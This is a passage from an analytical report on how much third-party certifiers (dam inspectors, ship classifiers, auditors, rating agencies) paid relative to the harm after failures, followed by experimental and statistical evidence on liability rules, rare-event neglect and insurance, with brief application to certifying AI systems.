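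The fine is a percentage of the company's own revenue, and the rate depends on matters such as how long the misconduct lasted and whether managers knew of it, not on the size of the disaster. The investigators wrote that they would have had the same case if the dam had never collapsed, so a false declaration about a dam above an empty valley would presumably have brought the same fine. Even at the highest rate, 20%, the fine would have been only R$3.6 million.

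The CGU fined Vale R$86 million for withholding information about the same dam, and Brazil's Superior Court of Justice upheld the fine, according to Brasil de Fato. Vale's fine was about 4,700 times the certifier's.

Vale also paid nearly all the compensation. In 2021 it signed an agreement worth R$37.68 billion with the public authorities of Minas Gerais, according to the state's news service, Agência Minas. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* calls it the largest agreement of its kind in Latin America at the time. Samora's *Vale settles $630m in cases related to Brumadinho disaster* reports that separate settlements with about 13,000 people had passed R$3 billion some three years after the collapse. Together, the agreement and settlements total about R$40.7 billion, or roughly R$2.2 million for every R$1 the certifier was fined.

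TÜV SÜD expressed condolences but offered no compensation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

### The lawsuit in Munich

A civil suit in Germany could change how much the certifier pays. According to Último Segundo, the claimants include 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims, as well as two municipalities. They are seeking more than €600 million, or about R$3.6 billion. The Munich court follows German procedure but applies Brazilian law. In May 2026 it heard an expert on that law, and in December it scheduled three days of testimony from two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer. A professor of geotechnics will also advise the court on whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough.

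The claimants are suing in Munich because the German parent company, TÜV SÜD AG, has more money than its Brazilian subsidiary. Their claim equals about 200 years of the subsidiary's 2019 revenue, so a judgment against the subsidiary alone would be worth little. TÜV SÜD AG replies that it took no part in issuing the declarations, which qualified engineers in Brazil prepared. If the court accepts this, the most that victims can collect will depend on the assets of the subsidiary, a small engineering firm. An international group could limit its losses this way wherever it certifies through local subsidiaries, however dangerous the thing it certifies.

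TÜV SÜD also contests causation. It says that the dam was stable when the subsidiary signed, that an official inspection in November 2018 raised no safety concerns, and that nobody has conclusively linked the declaration to the collapse. The subsidiary argued to the CGU that refusing to sign would have closed the dam but not evacuated the area below it, and that if collapse was already imminent, no remedy would have worked in time. The claimants say that a refusal would have led to evacuations and warnings. The CGU's lawyers similarly noted that, under the regulations, a refusal would have triggered the dam's emergency plan.

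This dispute matters for any certifier whose client has already built the dangerous thing. Refusing to certify a dam saves lives only if somebody acts on the refusal, and a defendant can always argue that nobody would have.

The company's other main defence is that the operator is responsible. At the first hearing, its lawyers pointed out that Vale had already agreed to pay about €6 billion, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil lawsuit against TÜV Süd has first hearing in Germany*. OECD's *Gesellschaft für bedrohte Völker Deutschland (GfbV) & TÜV SÜD AG* records that TÜV SÜD took the same position in response to a complaint under the international guidelines for multinational companies. But Vale had told a Brazilian court soon after the collapse that TÜV SÜD could be held responsible if it had not fulfilled its contract.

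If the claimants won everything they asked for, TÜV SÜD would have paid about 8% of the two companies' combined payments of roughly R$44 billion. That would be a serious penalty, but the court isn't expected to rule before 2027, eight years after the collapse. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, €600 million due in eight years is worth about €280 million at the start.

Individual employees can also face criminal prosecution. A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a legal campaign group that supports the complainants. Prosecutors in Munich have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. By December 2026 they had not decided whether to charge him, and the time limit expires in January 2029. An engineer deciding whether to sign a declaration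 may worry more about prison than about a suit against the parent company, which the parent's owners would pay for.

### Implants, tankers and a melon farm

The figures for the remaining cases are widely reported round numbers. They are precise enough to compare orders of magnitude but not smaller differences.

TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD, certified the quality system of the French implant maker PIP from 1997 until the fraud was discovered in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. PIP was insolvent, so public health systems and the women themselves paid most of the cost of removing them. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check the paperwork and procedures, not the implants.

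German courts rejected claims like Elisabeth Schmitt's, while French courts disagreed for years over whether the certifier was liable. A French commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered provisional payments of €3,000 to each claimant. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, France's highest civil court revived the claims in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021. Disputes over who qualified for compensation and how much each woman should receive continued afterward.

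A payment of €3,000 is much less than the €40,000 Schmitt sought, but the certifier owes it to each claimant, so the total grows with the number of women harmed. Of these cases, the French rulings came closest to the pattern that the theory of liability predicts.

The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship despite serious corrosion. RINA argued that it shared the sovereign immunity of Malta, where the ship was registered, but the French courts held that it had given up any immunity by taking part in the trial. In 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the ship's owner and manager. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. Damages came to about €200 million after appeals, and Total paid most of that.

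The *Prestige* spilled about three times as much oil in 2002, but the American Bureau of Shipping paid Spain nothing because Spain's suit against it failed. A Spanish court later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion. The shipowner's insurer resisted paying for years in the English courts, and Spanish taxpayers bore much of the cost in the meantime.

The certifier in the smaller spill therefore had more to pay. The difference came from the courts and legal rules involved, and had little to do with the size of the spills. France prosecuted RINA in a French court, which treated careless certification as a crime. Spain chose to sue in New York, under rules that protected the certifier from claims of ordinary carelessness.

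In 2011 an outbreak of listeria killed 33 people in the United States and made at least 147 ill. Investigators traced it to cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado. Weeks earlier, an auditor working for the food safety company Primus Labs had scored the farm's packing operation 96% and rated it "superior". The auditor noted in the report that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant, but deducted few points for it.

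Primus argued that it owed no duty to people who ate the melons, and that it had carried out the audit its client ordered. The farm went bankrupt in 2012. Its owners, who pleaded guilty to criminal charges, also sued Primus. Victims later reached settlements with Primus and with companies that had distributed and sold the fruit, but the terms are largely confidential, so the share Primus paid is not public.

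### Credit ratings after 2008

Before the financial crisis, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's gave their highest rating to thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings. When house prices fell, the agencies downgraded most of the recently issued securities, and investors took heavy losses.

The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that federally insured banks and credit unions had lost more than $5 billion by relying on its ratings. S&P replied that ratings were opinions, that few people had foreseen the housing collapse, and that the government was retaliating for S&P's 2011 downgrade of US debt. In 2015 S&P settled with the department and a group of states for $1.375 billion, withdrew the accusation of retaliation and admitted no violation of law. Moody's settled similar claims for about $864 million in 2017.

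These are the largest payments by certifiers in any of the eight cases, but their relative size depends on which losses they are compared with. S&P paid about 27% of the losses named in the federal suit. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2009 that institutions worldwide would lose about $2.7 trillion on U.S.-originated loans and securities, and the two settlements together equal about 0.08% of that.

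The ratings didn't cause all of those losses, and some of the loans had nothing to do with mortgages. But S&P's parent company was worth more than $20 billion when it settled and could have paid many times more, so inability to pay doesn't explain the gap. The chance of losing in court and the kinds of loss that courts would count limited the settlement to far less than the company could afford. Governments brought these suits mainly under laws against fraud, so the settlements also provide little evidence of what ordinary investors could have won by proving carelessness.

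### Arthur Andersen and FTX's auditor

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. Enron had hidden large debts in outside partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen said Enron had withheld information about the partnerships.

Andersen's staff had also destroyed Enron documents. The firm said the staff were following its ordinary record-keeping policy, but a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002. Clients had begun leaving months before the verdict. By the end of August, Andersen had given up its licences to audit public companies, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, had effectively ceased to exist. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

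Lawsuits contributed little to this outcome. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion. Andersen's American firm paid $72.5 million of that, or 1%, while three banks paid more than $6 billion.

The Andersen case is good evidence that clients and regulators can destroy a certifier far more thoroughly than a damages award can, but weaker evidence that they do so in proportion to the harm. Andersen collapsed because it was charged with destroying evidence, and it would have lost the same licences if Enron had been half the size. The collapse also removed one of the five largest accounting firms, which probably added to the reluctance Scholl describes.

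The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, owing its customers about $8 billion that it didn't have. The accounting firm Prager Metis had audited it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Prager Metis of falsely stating that its audits met professional standards and of failing to understand the risks in FTX's dealings with its sister trading firm, Alameda Research. Prager Metis settled in 2024 without admitting or denying the accusations. Its penalty over FTX was the $745,000 that Scholl mentions, and it stayed in business. FTX's bankruptcy estate repaid customers most of what they were owed, valued at the time of the collapse.

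### The share of the harm

This table shows each certifier's payment as a share of the harm, using the best available measure of harm in each case. These measures differ so much that only very large gaps between the shares are meaningful.

| Case | Measure of the harm | What the certifier paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erika* (RINA) | About €200 million in damages | Jointly liable with others; Total paid most | A minority |
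| *Prestige* (American Bureau of Shipping) | More than €1.5 billion in damage | Nothing to Spain | 0% |
| Enron (Arthur Andersen) | $7.2 billion recovered by shareholders | $72.5 million, and the loss of the firm | 1% |
| FTX (Prager Metis) | About $8 billion owed to customers | $745,000 | 0.009% |
| Brumadinho (TÜV SÜD), so far | R$40.7 billion paid by Vale | R$18,210 fine, under appeal when last reviewed | 0.00004% |
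| Brumadinho, if the Munich claim succeeds in full | About R$44.3 billion paid by both companies | R$3.6 billion | 8% |
| Mortgage ratings (S&P and Moody's) | $2.7 trillion in estimated losses | About $2.2 billion | 0.08% |
| PIP (TÜV Rheinland) | €40,000 sought by one patient | €3,000 provisional payment to each French claimant | 7.5% |
| Listeria (Primus Labs) | 33 deaths and at least 147 illnesses | Confidential | Unknown |

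The certifier usually paid for a very small share of the harm, but that share doesn't fall steadily as the harm grows. Enron and FTX had shortfalls of similar size, yet Andersen paid about a hundred times as much as Prager Metis, not counting the loss of the firm itself. The rating agencies contributed to by far the largest losses and paid a larger share than FTX's auditor. The Munich court's ruling alone could raise TÜV SÜD's share from almost nothing to 8% without any change in the harm.

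Differences in fault could explain some of the variation, but the shares differ by a factor of thousands, and most of that seems to come from where the victims sued, which company they could reach and which law applied. A certifier could learn from this record that a disaster might cost it nothing or everything, but would have trouble estimating how much more a disaster ten times as large would cost.

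The record is also biased because all eight cases became known through a failure. It leaves out any certifier that prevented a disaster by refusing a certificate for fear of a lawsuit. Confidential settlements hide some payments, and the table omits legal costs, higher insurance premiums and lost business. After the dam collapsed, for example, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary stopped offering specialised technical services and engineering consultancy.

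A low payment may also be right. Vale ran the dam, ignored safety advice and earned the profits from the mine, so it should have paid most of the compensation on almost any view of fault. No American court found that the American Bureau of Shipping had been reckless about the *Prestige*. Under a negligence rule, TÜV SÜD may owe the victims nothing, regardless of how many people died, if the expert in Munich persuades the judges that 1.09 was a reasonable safety factor for that dam in 2018.

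## Experiments on liability, auditors and rare losses

After a failure, researchers can add up what the certifier paid, but they can't rerun the case under a different liability rule to see whether the certifier would have checked more carefully. They can come close in an experiment by putting people in the same situation, changing only the rule, and comparing how much care people take.

### Students playing auditors

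In a laboratory market, volunteers trade for real money under rules the researchers set. *The Methodology of Laboratory Markets and Its Implications for Agency Research* (1985) used such markets to test predictions about the price and quality of agents' services under negligence and strict liability. Dopuch and King then compared the two liability rules for auditors in *Negligence versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (1990).

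*An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability* (King and Schwartz, 2000) is the auditing experiment closest to the question of calibration, because it varied the measure of damages as well as the liability rule. Under out-of-pocket damages, the auditor repays what the investor lost, so damages grow with the size of the investment. Under the other measure, damages don't depend on how much was invested. King and Schwartz combined each measure with each liability rule, giving four regimes.

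The pattern of choices mostly matched the model, but the amounts did not. To find the source of the errors, King and Schwartz checked whether subjects misjudged what others would do, or judged correctly and then chose badly. Subjects playing auditors predicted investments most accurately under strict liability with out-of-pocket damages, but under that regime they were also least likely to choose the best response to their predictions. King and Schwartz concluded that noneconomic factors probably affected the choices.

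This only partly supports calibrated caution. The claim that a certifier will respond in proportion to a larger harm is about amounts, which the model predicted incorrectly. The auditors also forecast best and responded worst under the regime in which damages follow the investor's loss most closely.

Under negligence, the penalty also depends on how jurors react to the harm. *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000) found in an experiment that the consequences of an audit failure could affect the standard of care jurors applied. If jurors demand more care after a worse loss, the chance of liability rises with the harm, and a certifier's expected liability grows faster than the harm until the damages exceed what it can pay. But a certifier that expects jurors to condemn even a good audit after a large enough loss might not take more care.

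### Injurers who cannot pay in full

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, tested what happens when an injurer doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it might cause. They recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, who first earned their starting money by doing arithmetic so that they would think of it as their own. The two slowest students in each session of 32 went home.

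Each potential injurer had 40 tokens, worth about €6.70, and faced a 5% chance of an accident in each of five rounds. Spending one token on a precaution reduced the chance to 1% for that round. An accident wiped out another student's money, either 30 or 50 tokens. Under strict liability, injurers had to compensate the victim as far as their own tokens allowed. Under negligence, they paid only if they hadn't bought the precaution in that round. The students played the five rounds twice, and everyone made the injurer's choices before learning who actually had that role.

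The table shows how often they bought the precaution.

| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim could lose 30 tokens, which the injurer could repay | 47% | 68% | 69% |
| Victim could lose 50 tokens, which the injurer could not fully repay | 53% | 64% | 72% |
| Prediction for a self-interested injurer | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Liability made people more careful, but by much less than the theory predicts, mainly because half of them were careful even without it. The difference between strict liability and negligence was not statistically significant. Under no liability, students who described themselves as more selfish bought fewer precautions. That link disappeared under liability, which suggests that the law mainly changed the behaviour of selfish people.

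*Laws and Norms* also suggests that liability affects behaviour through more than financial penalties. It compared no liability, strict liability and negligence in an experiment where people could gain by actions that might hurt strangers. In some versions, enforcement was too weak for the financial penalty to deter anyone. Liability rules strengthened considerate behaviour, and strict liability appeared to do so more. A certifier with little to lose might therefore still respond somewhat to a legal duty.

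The size of the harm made no significant difference under either liability rule in the Jena experiment. Under strict liability, the precaution cost one token and removed a 4% chance of losing everything for injurers who couldn't pay in full. These injurers still had at least 35 tokens, so the precaution saved them at least 1.4 tokens on average and was worth buying. Only an injurer with fewer than 25 tokens should have stopped buying it, and no one in the experiment had that few. A later study, *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, calls the lack of any effect from insolvency striking, but these numbers make it less so.

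The result therefore doesn't contradict Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms. An injurer with 22 tokens would have tested that account. Under strict liability, the precaution would save it 0.88 tokens, less than the price, so theory predicts that it wouldn't take the precaution. Under negligence, the precaution would save it 1.1 tokens, more than the price, by removing the entire 5% chance of having to pay, so theory predicts that it would.

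Each group also had only 30 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points between the larger harm and the smaller one.

The size of the harm did matter in one comparison, where students who faced no liability and had already played five rounds were more careful when the victim had 50 tokens than when the victim had 30. Angelova and colleagues suggest that liability crowded out this concern for the victim. If they are right, a liability rule could make people more careful on average but less sensitive to how much others stand to lose. This evidence comes from one comparison among several, in half of the data, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

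An earlier 35-round experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) had a different result, according to Angelova and colleagues. People kept fairly steadily to the required level of care under negligence, but under strict liability they took too much care in the early rounds and too little in the final ones. Research on how people learn about rare events suggests one possible reason for such a decline.

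### Losses that people have not seen

People's decisions about whether to pay for a precaution depend heavily on whether they have a written description of the odds or only past experience to go on.

Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons, for 400 rounds according to *Description- versus experience-based choice*. In one version, the first button always paid 3, and the second had an 80% chance of paying 4 and otherwise paid nothing. People chose the risky button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky (1979) described the same choice in writing, only 20% of people took the risk. People who learned by pressing the buttons behaved as if the chance of getting nothing hardly mattered.

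The first group had made many choices and the second group only one, which could have explained the gap. To rule that out, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students at the Technion in Israel make a single paid choice in each problem, at two cents a point (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). Half read the odds before choosing, while the other half could first press each button as often as they liked without winning or losing anything.

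One of the six problems resembles a certifier's decision about whether to pay for a test. The student could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned from the buttons.

Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience led people to give rare events less weight. Five of the six differences were statistically significant. The students who read descriptions had the opposite bias, giving rare events more weight than the odds justified.

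Hertwig and colleagues found two reasons why experience misleads people. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times, or about seven times per button. An outcome that comes up 10% of the time has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven tries. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied then gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often.

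The other reason is that people paid more attention to recent outcomes. The outcomes a student saw in the second half of their button presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events are seldom among the most recent, so they have less influence even on people who have seen them.

A certifier that has passed many systems without a catastrophe is in much the same position as a student who kept pressing the button and never saw the large loss. If each pass carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, a certifier has about a 90% chance of passing 100 systems without one. A careless certifier whose passes are ten times as risky still has a 37% chance of a clean record. With clean records, both could sincerely conclude from experience that their methods work.

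This matters for calibration because a certifier that treats the probability of disaster as zero has no more reason to prevent a $5 billion harm than a $50 million one, even if the law would make it pay in full for both. Experience could also distort which risks it chooses to address, since it would remember faults that turn up every few months but would never have seen the rarest failures.

Written scenarios might help by describing harms that the certifier has not seen in its own work. A scenario could trace how a certified model might help someone disable a power grid, and an actuarial model could estimate the probability and cost. Hertwig and colleagues use vaccines to illustrate how such descriptions can change a decision. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while their doctor has probably never seen a case. The parents and doctor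 may disagree about the risk even though the doctor knows the same statistic. The example is not one of the paper's results, but it also suggests that a certifier's staff could know the odds and still rely on what they have seen.

The effect of a description may also wear off. Erev reports in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that people are at first too sensitive to rare outcomes they have read about, but once they get feedback, most behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me". A scenario that alarmed a certifier in its first year might therefore have little influence after five years without a disaster. Repeating the exercise could help. An insurance premium based on the actuarial model could also help, because the certifier would pay it every year, even when nothing went wrong.

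People who read a description of the odds also may not respond in proportion to them. According to Kahneman and Tversky's theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so a tenfold increase in probability produces less than a tenfold increase in concern. The students in these experiments read the true odds, while any probability given for an AI catastrophe is partly a guess.

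### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative field experiment on certifiers changed how they were paid and checked, but not their liability. In Gujarat, India, heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification, and its reports for other plants can become void. This resembles revocation in Ball's scheme, where a certifier's other clients also lose their protection.

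That penalty is severe on paper, but plants chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator gave most reports only a formal review because it thought they were inaccurate. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around two cities. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they made these changes:

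- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

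Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% were over the limit when the engineers repeated the measurements. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

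The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a fairly modest reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They consider the extreme readings genuine and prefer the larger figure.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when it was more than ten times the limit. This pattern suggests that firms respond to a penalty that grows with the violation, provided that someone measures the violation honestly. The experiment didn't vary the penalties, though, so the dirtiest plants may have cut the most for other reasons.

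Auditors seem to have responded more to a small penalty they expected to face than to a large one they didn't expect. The most and least accurate auditors differed in pay by only 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, much less than the value of a certification, yet the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when this payment scheme began. Duflo and colleagues introduced the scheme together with other changes, so they can't say how much each contributed.

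No auditor in the experiment faced a new risk of being sued, and their payments for accuracy didn't depend on how many people the pollution could hurt. The result therefore supports common payment funds and frequent inspections, such as those Kalkar and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show that auditors would take more care when the possible harm was larger.

Checking an AI certifier would also be harder than remeasuring a plant's waste water a few days later, because an inspector may not be able to tell whether the certifier ran the right tests.

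### Small stakes and frequent feedback

The Jena students earned an average of €8.65 for an hour's work. An experiment with stakes that small can test whether people understand a liability rule and respond to it in the expected direction, but not how a company behaves when a judgment could destroy it.

Real certifiers may follow the theory more closely than students do. *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* reports that in the 1990s the largest accounting firms were spending more than 15% of their audit and accounting revenue on liability cover. A firm that spends that much can afford lawyers and actuaries to study its exposure. But certifiers may also be less considerate than the students, who made careful decisions half the time even without liability. The students' victims were sitting in the same room, and the students had no clients threatening to leave if the work took too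 long.

Feedback is a more serious obstacle to drawing conclusions about catastrophes. After every round, the Jena students learned whether they had caused an accident and how many of 14 other students had. With a 5% accident rate, they could expect to hear of an accident every round or two if nobody took precautions. Even the rarest event in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had a 2.5% chance, 25 times the 0.1% in the certifier example. If people neglect events more as they become rarer, these experiments understate how much people neglect catastrophes.

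The harm in the Jena experiment also rose only from 30 tokens to 50, much less than the tenfold increase in the question put to Ball. A better test would give every injurer 40 tokens and several levels of care to choose from, then vary the victim's possible loss from 20 tokens to 200. Under strict liability, the theory predicts that care will rise until the loss reaches 40 tokens and then stop rising. A version with accidents so rare that most players never saw one would test whether care still rises with losses up to 40 tokens.

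## Statistical studies of hazardous firms and of certifiers

Courts and legislatures sometimes change how much one group of companies can lose without changing it for similar companies elsewhere. Economists can then compare the two groups, which have far more money at stake than the students in Jena did. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same years. The result is the effect of the law if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

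Most of these studies are about polluters, because governments record leaks and spills. Fewer are about auditors and rating agencies, whose mistakes are harder to count.

### More care everywhere, or more care where it matters most

A firm that fears lawsuits more might become a little more careful about everything, or it might concentrate on the harms that would cost the most. The reader who questioned Ball wanted the second kind of care, but we can't distinguish the two from a simple count of accidents.

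Suppose two states pass different laws on leaking tanks, and both start with the same number of leaks. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After law A | After law B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leaks, costing $10,000 each | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Large leaks, costing $10 million each | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| All leaks | 110 | 88 | 98 |
| Total harm | $101 million | $81 million | $31 million |

Law A made owners more cautious in general, and large and small leaks both fell by 20%. Law B made owners attend to the largest harms, so it reduced the number of leaks by only 11% but the harm by 69%. Researchers have to sort the harms by size to see this difference, because a count of leaks alone would make law A look more effective.

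Under the judgment-proof model, if a law raises the most a firm can lose from $50 million to $500 million, the firm's reasons to prevent a $5 million harm don't change. Only harms above $50 million should get more care. A study that found equal improvement across harms of every size after such a law would count against the model.

### Moving danger into firms that cannot pay

Some companies can choose how much they stand to lose from liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The eventual damages are large, and the delay gives a company many ways to avoid paying them. For example, it can leave the dangerous stage of production to a small separate firm that may no longer exist when the workers fall ill.

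Ringleb and Wiggins studied small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that included a shift in liability rules in the early 1970s. They link the shift to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors, and conclude that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem.

The new firms may have another explanation. Hamilton (2000) shows that when liability increases, small, high-cost firms are likely to enter an imperfectly competitive market if the average damage rises with the industry's output. That could happen even if every new firm meant to pay its debts. A count of new firms also shows only where the dangerous work went, not how carefully anyone did it.

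Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, came closer to measuring care itself. They studied Superfund, the American law that lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make the owner or operator of a toxic site pay to clean it up. The average clean-up costs $43 million, and some cost far more. The EPA has claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it claimed.

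Until 1998, the EPA's chances of collecting from a parent company when its subsidiary couldn't pay depended on where the plant was. In circuits with about half of the plants in the study, federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some of them, if it merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere protected the parent unless it had abused the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling reduced what a parent could lose in the first group of circuits.

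Akey and Appel used reports to the EPA from 1994 to 2003, covering plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. They mainly compared plants with the same parent, some in circuits where the ruling changed the law and some in circuits where it changed little. After the ruling, the affected plants put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. Their 2018 draft put the increase at 10%. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more.

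The extra waste came from plants cutting back, by at least 15%, on changes to equipment and processes that reduce waste. It didn't come from extra production, since output and employment barely moved. Investors seem to have seen some value in the new protection, because shares in the parents with the most affected plants gained about 1% more than expected around the time of the Supreme Court hearing, though not around the decision itself.

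In nearly 85% of the entries, the plant put none of the chemical into the ground, so Akey and Appel added one to the pounds released and analysed the logarithm of the sum. The 5% to 9% figure is the effect relative to the average of that logarithm, which isn't quite the same as a 5% to 9% rise in pounds. The result held when they added 1,000 pounds instead of one, and when they looked only at plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling.

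The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, while those with better payment records showed no reliable increase. The judgment-proof model predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary runs out of money. The effect was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rewarded share-price volatility, which fits the earlier point that decision-makers may have different stakes from the firm. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the affected and unaffected plants in each subgroup also differed in other ways.

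They also came closer than anyone else in this group to testing whether firms pay more attention to larger harms. About 62% of their observations involve chemicals known to harm people. Releases of these chemicals and of less harmful ones rose by similar amounts, which looks like plants became less careful with both kinds. The researchers had expected only the less harmful releases to rise, because other regulations might have made it costly to release more of the harmful chemicals.

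This test is rough, though. The parent companies saved the cost of a clean-up, and a chemical with no known effect on people may still be expensive to dig out of the ground. A chemical may also be harmful even if it is missing from the EPA's health database. A better test would compare sites that a subsidiary could afford to clean up with sites whose clean-up would bankrupt it.

Akey and Appel review earlier research on pollution, which is divided on whether liability deters firms. Alberini and Austin (2002) linked strict liability to fewer environmental accidents, but Shapira and Zingales (2017) argued that firms can be well aware of their legal liability for pollution and still not be deterred.

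The *Bestfoods* result is relevant to certification groups that work through local subsidiaries, as TÜV SÜD did in Brazil. The American data suggest that some parent companies with this protection would spend modestly less on care.

### Making firms insure

By contrast, Texas made it harder in 2001 for oil and gas producers to escape their debts through bankruptcy. Boomhower studied the change using state records in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the rule required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. Insurers considered each driller's finances and safety record when setting its premium.

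Large drillers already had plenty to lose, so the rule should have mattered mainly to small ones. Small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules in the two years after the rule than in the two years before, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. Since both groups faced the same oil prices and the same inspectors, the contrast is good evidence that the small drillers had been ignoring harm they couldn't pay for.

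Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. Many small drillers cut production, those with the worst environmental records left the market, and larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Whether careless firms improve or close matters for certifiers, though the public may not care which happens to drillers. There may be only a few certifiers to begin with, and an insurance rule that worked mostly by closing the careless ones would leave even fewer.

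The guarantees in this industry still cover little of the harm. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds, which work much like insurance, against a projected $37.9 billion to plug and clean up its wells, or about 1.5%. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 states, and recommended varying them with factors that make a well expensive to plug, such as its depth and proximity to groundwater. Small drillers were therefore responding to a requirement that probably left most of the harm uncovered, so their response doesn't show that they began to take all of it into account.

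A study of fuel tanks shows in more detail how an insurer can change what a firm does. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required gas stations to prove they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to cover the cost. Owners typically paid a flat fee of about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or rusting. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going.

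Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. At those prices, an owner could save more than $3,000 by replacing three 25-year-old tanks immediately rather than a year later.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records on about 236,000 tanks. This table shows leaks per 100 facilities each year in Michigan and Illinois.

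| | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, which switched to private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois, which kept its state fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

Michigan's extra reduction relative to Illinois, 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities, is 23% of the rate Michigan started with. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs. Roughly half of the extra reduction came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan didn't close more stations than Illinois, but the ones it closed had been leakier.

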